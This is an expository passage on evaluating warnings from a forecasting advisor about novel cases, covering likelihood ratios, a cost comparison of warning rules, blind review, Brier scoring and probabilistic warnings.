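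where the hit rate is the share of novel cases that receive a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of routine cases that do. If every case gets a warning, both rates are 100%, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. A warning issued at random half of the time also has a ratio of 1. The detector in the earlier example of 100 cases, which caught four of the five novel ones and flagged a tenth of the routine ones, has a ratio of 8. Its warnings raise the probability that a case is novel from 5% to 30%.

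A high ratio alone doesn't make one warning rule better than another, because a detector that flags only the clearest cases may miss most of the novel ones. Suppose staff check every flagged case, a check prevents all the damage from a novel case, and each missed novel case costs £40,000.

| Rule for warning | Novel cases flagged (of 5) | Routine cases flagged (of 95) | Flagged cases that are novel | Total cost if a check costs £3,000 | Total cost if a check costs £10,000 |
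|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | – | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Always | 5 | 95 | 5% | £300,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Detector above | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | £80,500 | £175,000 |
| Stricter detector | 2 | 1 | 67% | £129,000 | £150,000 |

The stricter detector's warnings are right more often, but it is the better choice only when checks are expensive. At either price for a check, warning about everything costs more than never warning.

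Scoring real warnings is harder because an organization has to decide afterwards which cases were novel. Forecast accuracy isn't enough to show this, because unlikely events sometimes happen under unchanged conditions and a forecaster can be lucky after conditions change. The organization can require each warning to name the cause that may have changed, and reviewers who don't know the outcome can then check whether it did. They also need to check a sample of unflagged cases, or nobody would find the changes that the advisor missed. For every flagged case, the organization can keep two forecasts, one from the base rate alone and one adjusted for the warning, and compare their Brier scores over time.

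Measuring a detector's hit rate takes many novel cases. A detector that catches half of them in the long run still has a 19% chance of catching at least four out of five. Few organizations face enough breaks from precedent to measure the rate from their own experience. They could also test the advisor on old questions about known breaks, mixed with similar questions where the pattern held, as long as the advisor's training data end before the outcomes.

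An advisor can also replace the yes-or-no warning with a probability that the case is novel. In the example above, the organization should check any case with a probability above 7.5% if a check costs £3,000, or above 25% if it costs £10,000. The advisor then doesn't need to know the price of a check, and the organization can use the Brier score to evaluate these warnings as it does the advisor's other forecasts. But an advisor that always gave a probability of 5% would be well calibrated and no more useful than a standing disclaimer, so the organization must also confirm that the probabilities are higher in the cases that prove to be novel.
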